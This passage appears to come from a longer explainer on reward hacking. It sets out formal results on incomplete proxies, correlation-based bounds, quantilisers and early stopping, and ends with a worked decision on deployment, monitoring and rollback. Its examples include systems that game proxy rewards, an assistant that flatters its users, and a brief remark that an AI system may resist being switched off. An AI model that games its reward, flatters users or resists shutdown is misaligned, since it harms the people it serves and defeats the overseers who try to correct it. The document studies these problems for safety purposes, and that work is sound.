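Withholding the system keeps people at the baseline whatever the robot is like, and it requires no knowledge of true utility. But it gives up every possible benefit, and a developer who always followed this rule would never deploy a system with an incomplete proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the result unsatisfying because the worst case is a robot that ruins the diversity of a content feed without earning any extra revenue.

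The rule can even be wrong for such a robot. In Neth's second world, happiness and beauty both start at 2, so the baseline true utility is 4. The robot could first reduce beauty to 0 for almost no gain in happiness, leaving true utility at about 2. But it must eventually maximise happiness, which brings true utility to 4.25. Stopping the robot when beauty reaches 0 would therefore leave people about 2 below the baseline, when letting it finish would have left them 0.25 above it.

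### Holding the omitted attributes fixed

If the robot could leave every omitted attribute unchanged, the designers could use true utility as the proxy, with those attributes fixed at their starting values. Any rise in the proxy would then be an equal rise in true utility. One NeurIPS reviewer called this result, Proposition 2, "more a definition than a theorem".

The restriction would help the content feed that starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), where maximising revenue and engagement quality lowered true utility from 18 to 14.14. With diversity and well-being fixed at 6, the system can draw only on the unused part of the budget, and true utility ends at 19.48. The best feasible state has a true utility of 20, so the restriction gives up only 0.52 here.

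The designers still need roughly the right weights for the attributes they include in the proxy. If the proxy gives revenue more than about 6.9 times the weight of engagement quality, the restricted system also leaves the feed below 18, because it can sacrifice engagement quality for revenue.

Another reviewer objected to the restriction itself. If a tree is growing near the robot and its height isn't in the proxy, the robot has to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant. The reviewer concluded that the method suits only a world where nothing but the robot causes change, and added that it might not be a good idea even if it were easy to implement.

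A natural fix is to keep each omitted attribute on the path it would have followed without the robot, so that a growing tree keeps growing. If the proxy is then higher than it would have been without the robot, people end up above the baseline. But the designers have to predict that path for every omitted attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider it hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes, and predicting how each of them would have changed is harder still.

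### Revising the proxy before it goes wrong

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a better result by assuming an *efficient* robot, which never changes an attribute more than it needs to in order to reach its proxy value. Such a robot may still reduce well-being, but only to free resources for revenue or engagement.

Theorem 3 gives a way to choose this robot's proxy. The designers include the J attributes with the highest current sensitivity, meaning those for which a unit of the resource adds most to true utility. The proxy is again true utility with the other attributes fixed at their present values. Under the theorem, any efficient change that raises this proxy also raises true utility, provided the state stays close enough to the present one. This is because the robot moves resources from attributes where they do less good to attributes where they do more. The theorem requires true utility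 to be concave, the cost function to be convex, and both to be smooth.

The guarantee covers only small changes, since sensitivities change as the robot works. The designers can extend it over a series of small changes by choosing a new proxy at each interval (Proposition 4). True utility keeps rising as long as the robot stays in the safe neighbourhood between checks. The guarantee ends when the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive.

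In the town that divides 10 units of water between farms and homes, the farms start with 2 units and have the higher sensitivity, so the first proxy should be the farms' water. If the town reviews the proxy after the system moves each unit, it stops when both sides have 5, which is the best state. If it waits until the system has moved 7 units, the homes have 1 left, and true utility has fallen from its starting value of 2.77 to 2.20.

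For the content feed above, the theorem gives a proxy made up of revenue and engagement quality, the same proxy that eventually did the harm. It is a good proxy until all four attributes reach 5, and the loss comes from keeping it after that. But if the designers could include only one attribute, the theorem would not give a proxy at the start, because revenue and engagement quality are tied for highest sensitivity.

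Proposition 5 combines revision with the previous method. At each interval, the proxy includes the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds all the others fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to the best feasible state. In the feed, the system might first balance revenue against well-being, bringing both to 5.24 and true utility to 19.49. It then balances engagement quality against diversity, bringing true utility to 19.97. Two more rounds bring all four attributes to 5 and true utility to 20.

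The second reviewer pointed out that finding the most sensitive attributes requires knowing both true utility and the cost function. Designers who knew true utility could use it as the objective. Neth makes the same objection and adds that the proxy may have to include any attribute at some stage. People would therefore need to be able to measure all the attributes, but they use proxies because they can't.

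This objection is weaker when the proxy includes only one attribute. Designers then need to know only which attribute would benefit most from a little more of the resource now, and they can use any measure that rises with that attribute. A town council may well know that its crops are dying while its residents water their lawns, even if it couldn't write down a utility function. But for the feed, someone would have to compare what a minute of attention adds to well-being with what it adds to revenue.

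### Staying close to the reference policy

Another approach limits how far the system's behaviour can move from the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues count a result as reward hacking only if true reward falls below that policy's level. If the reference policy fairly represents what would happen without the system, avoiding reward hacking in their sense means doing at least as well as not deploying it.

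They assume that the proxy and true reward have a correlation of r under the reference policy, and prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

Both gains are measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how differently the new and reference policies behave. It is zero if both policies visit each state and take each action with the same frequency, and grows quickly if the new policy spends time in states the reference policy rarely visits.

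The proof splits the standardised proxy into r times the standardised true reward and a remainder. Under the reference policy, the remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − r². Changing the policy can raise the remainder's mean by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from true reward.

With a correlation of 0.8 and a χ² divergence of 0.25, the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with true reward can account for at most 0.3 of the proxy's gain. If the proxy has gained 0.4, true reward must have gained at least 0.125. Developers can measure the proxy's gain and estimate the divergence without seeing true reward, so they only have to assume the correlation.

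The bound would have given a warning in the example where the system stays at the instrumental goal instead of going round the loop. The proxy's correlation with true reward is 0.995, but people reach that goal only once in 102 steps, so staying there gives a χ² of 101. The proxy gains 0.40 standard deviations, and the remainder could account for as much as 1.00. The bound therefore allows true reward to fall by 0.60, which is what happens. (This calculation compares only the states that the policies visit, which Laidlaw and colleagues allow when reward doesn't depend on the action.)

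They tested penalties of this kind in five simulations. In one, some cars blocked the slip roads to a motorway, which raised the average speed but left other drivers waiting indefinitely. In another, the proxy put the cost of insulin ahead of a diabetic patient's health. In a third, the proxy left out the political consequences of lockdowns during a pandemic. In the fourth, a robot that waters tomatoes got extra proxy reward for standing where all the plants looked watered. In the fifth, a chatbot maximised the score from a small reward model, while a larger reward model provided the true reward. The table gives the median true reward.

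| Simulation | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, the system did worse than the reference policy every time. A penalty on actions did little to protect the diabetic patient, because giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in behaviour but eventually takes blood glucose far outside the healthy range. For the chatbot, penalising actions and penalising states are equivalent, so the last two columns differ only in the kind of divergence.

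These results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which developers couldn't identify without seeing true reward. The theorem also applies only to policies that stay within the states and actions the reference policy reaches. It lets developers recognise some safe policies but doesn't guarantee a gain, because the reference policy may be the only safe one they find.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the system against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. If P is the proxy's gain, again in standard deviations, their lower bound on the true gain is

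rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²).

In the example with a correlation of 0.8, the new bound is 0.14 instead of 0.125. Both bounds become positive at the same point, so the new one estimates the gain better but doesn't show that any more policies are safe.

In the same five simulations, the new method outperformed the earlier one on worst-case rewards and roughly matched it on the actual true reward. For traffic and the pandemic, Liu and colleagues also drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations. Over a wide range of correlations, their policies earned rewards that were higher on average and varied less. Some of the improvement came from measuring divergence more carefully. The earlier method estimates divergence with a second neural network. That network had received too little training, so the system still visited states that the reference policy never reached. Training the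 network for longer improved the earlier method too.

The correlation is still a guess, and Liu and colleagues concede that there is no principled way to choose it. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood glucose. In states that the reference policy never visits, the correlation places no limit on how bad true reward can be, and they left such cases out of their worst-case calculations. They also tried combining several reward models for the chatbot, but this improved only slightly on the reference policy. Neth cautions more generally that several proxies can all miss the same attribute.

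### Quantilisers

Laidlaw and colleagues mention an older way to limit optimisation, the *quantiliser*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantiliser ranks the actions the reference policy might take by their proxy scores and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how often the reference policy would take each action. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top tenth.

A quantiliser makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference policy. For any measure of harm that is never negative, the expected harm is then at most 1/q times that of the reference policy. If q = 0.1 and the reference policy causes an accident once in 10,000 uses, the quantiliser causes one at most once in 1,000 uses. This bound holds whatever the proxy's errors are, so nobody has to estimate a correlation.

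The assistant that sometimes flatters its users shows how q affects the result. The first row is its reference policy.

| q | Poor | Good | Flattering | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Picking from the top half (q = 0.5) discards the poor answers and makes flattering ones only twice as common as under the reference policy. At q = 0.1, flattering answers are ten times as common, the most the guarantee allows. People are still better off at that point than under the reference policy, but they are worse off once q falls below about 0.04.

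The guarantee limits expected harm but doesn't ensure a net gain. If the reference policy's expected harm is 0.5, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 may have an expected harm of up to 5, so in the worst case its expected benefit has to rise by at least 4.5 to compensate. The multiplier also compounds if the system quantilises each step separately. After three steps with q = 0.1, some sequences of actions can be 1,000 times as likely as under the reference policy. To keep the tenfold limit, the quantiliser has to rank whole sequences, which is difficult when the system acts for a long time.

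The bound that Laidlaw and colleagues prove gives the correlation between proxy and true reward needed to guarantee that a quantiliser helps. A quantiliser that picks from the top fraction q has a χ² divergence of 1/q − 1. If proxy scores are normally distributed, the correlation must be above 0.60 when picking from the top half, above 0.81 for the top tenth and above 0.96 for the top hundredth.

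### Stopping early

Developers can also let the system optimise freely at first and stop it before true utility falls. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the geometry of the problem to derive a rule for when to stop. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. Every reward function then has a direction in which it rises fastest. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two disagree, and developers have to assume that this angle is at most some value θ.

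An idealised optimiser starts from random behaviour and moves straight in the proxy's direction until it reaches the edge of what is possible. It then turns and continues along the edge. After each turn, the proxy rises less over the same distance, and true reward may begin to fall. The rule is to stop once the proxy's rise per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its initial rate.

If θ is 30 degrees, sin θ is a half. When the proxy rises at half its initial rate, the optimiser is moving at 60 degrees to the proxy's direction. A true reward 30 degrees to the other side of the proxy is then at right angles to the optimiser's movement, so it neither rises nor falls. If the proxy rises any more slowly, some true reward within 30 degrees of the proxy is falling.

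Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds with randomly generated rewards. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, true reward rose and later fell. The rule prevented every one of these declines, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the kind of world. Much of this loss is unavoidable because the rule stops optimisation as soon as any reward within an angle θ of the proxy would fall, when the true reward may still be rising. If developers assume too small an angle, the rule may stop too late to prevent any of the harm.

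Stopping at the first possible decline is also stricter than avoiding net harm requires. The theorem applies to any two policies, so developers can compare the current policy with the one they started from. If the proxy's rise per unit of distance between the two policies is at least sin θ times its initial rate, no true reward within an angle θ of the proxy is lower than at the start. This test counts the fast early gains, so it usually allows optimisation to continue for longer. It closely resembles the bound that Laidlaw and colleagues use, because a correlation r is the cosine of an angle and √(1 − r²) is its sine, but it uses a different measure of distance.

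Neth suggests that people who know neither an angle nor a correlation run the system, watch whether things seem to be getting better or worse, and stop it if they get worse. They can then look for a better proxy and try again. This rule requires only a sense of whether things are improving, but it guarantees less, because if true utility falls from the first step, it will already be below the baseline when they stop.

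Delay makes the rule less reliable. Suppose a system adds 1 to true utility each month for six months and then lowers it by 2 each month. If people notice and stop the system after two months of decline, they keep a net gain of 2, but if they take four months, they have a net loss of 2. Neth also notes that an AI system may resist being switched off, and that governments may have legal or institutional reasons to continue a policy whose proxy is failing.

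### A worked decision

These rules help people to stop in time, but they may still be too late. Suppose that a system leaves people 10 above the baseline if they stop it in time and 40 below if it runs on. If p is the chance that they stop it in time, the expected result of deploying it is

10p − 40(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is greater than 0.8. In general, with a gain of G and a loss of L, the chance has to exceed L/(G + L).

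The developers believe the chance is 70 per cent, so deploying the system would lose 5 on average and they should withhold it. The table uses made-up but plausible figures to show how some precautions would change this.

| Plan | Result if stopped in time | Result if it runs on | Chance needed | Expected result at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy as it is | 10 | −40 | 80% | −5.0 |
| Cap the optimisation | 6 | −12 | 67% | 0.6 |
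| Prepare a rollback | 10 | −16 | 62% | 2.2 |
| Run a trial first | 8 | −9 | 53% | 2.9 |
| Trial and rollback | 8 | −4.2 | 34% | 4.3 |

The cap limits how far the system can push the proxy. It helps here because it reduces the loss by more than two thirds and the gain by less than half. A cap that halved both would leave the required chance of stopping in time at 80 per cent. Caps often remove a larger share of the loss than of the gain, because much of the harm tends to come late. If the developers know where the break-even point is and set the cap below it, the chance of stopping in time no longer matters because there is no loss to avoid.

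The rollback plan is meant to restore what people had before. In the table, it works two times in three, but even then it leaves people 4 below the baseline because it can't undo everything. When it fails, they lose the full 40, so the average loss is 16. Developers who have never rehearsed a rollback should assume lower odds of success.

Running the trial reduces the result by 1. The trial rejects 80 per cent of the harmless-looking but dangerous systems, which would otherwise have run on too long, and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of those that people would have stopped in time. The average result is therefore a loss of 0.2 × 40 + 1 = 9 for the dangerous systems and a gain of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 for the others. A system that passes has a 91 per cent chance of being one that people would stop in time.

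These results all depend on an honest estimate of p. Developers who put it at 90 per cent would expect a gain of 5 from deploying the system as it is, but if the real chance is 70 per cent, they should expect a loss of 5. The time people took to notice earlier failures is better evidence of p than the developers' confidence in their monitoring.

The assumption that the trial catches 80 per cent of dangerous systems is also optimistic if the trial and the later monitoring miss the same harms. Neither a six-month trial nor a monthly report will detect harm that takes three years to appear. If the trial catches only half of the dangerous systems, the expected result at 70 per cent falls to −0.7, and withholding is again the better choice. If it catches none of them, the required chance rises to 84 per cent, which is higher than with no trial. The trial is worthwhile only if it lasts longer than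 the likely delay before harm appears or measures something that the monitoring will miss.
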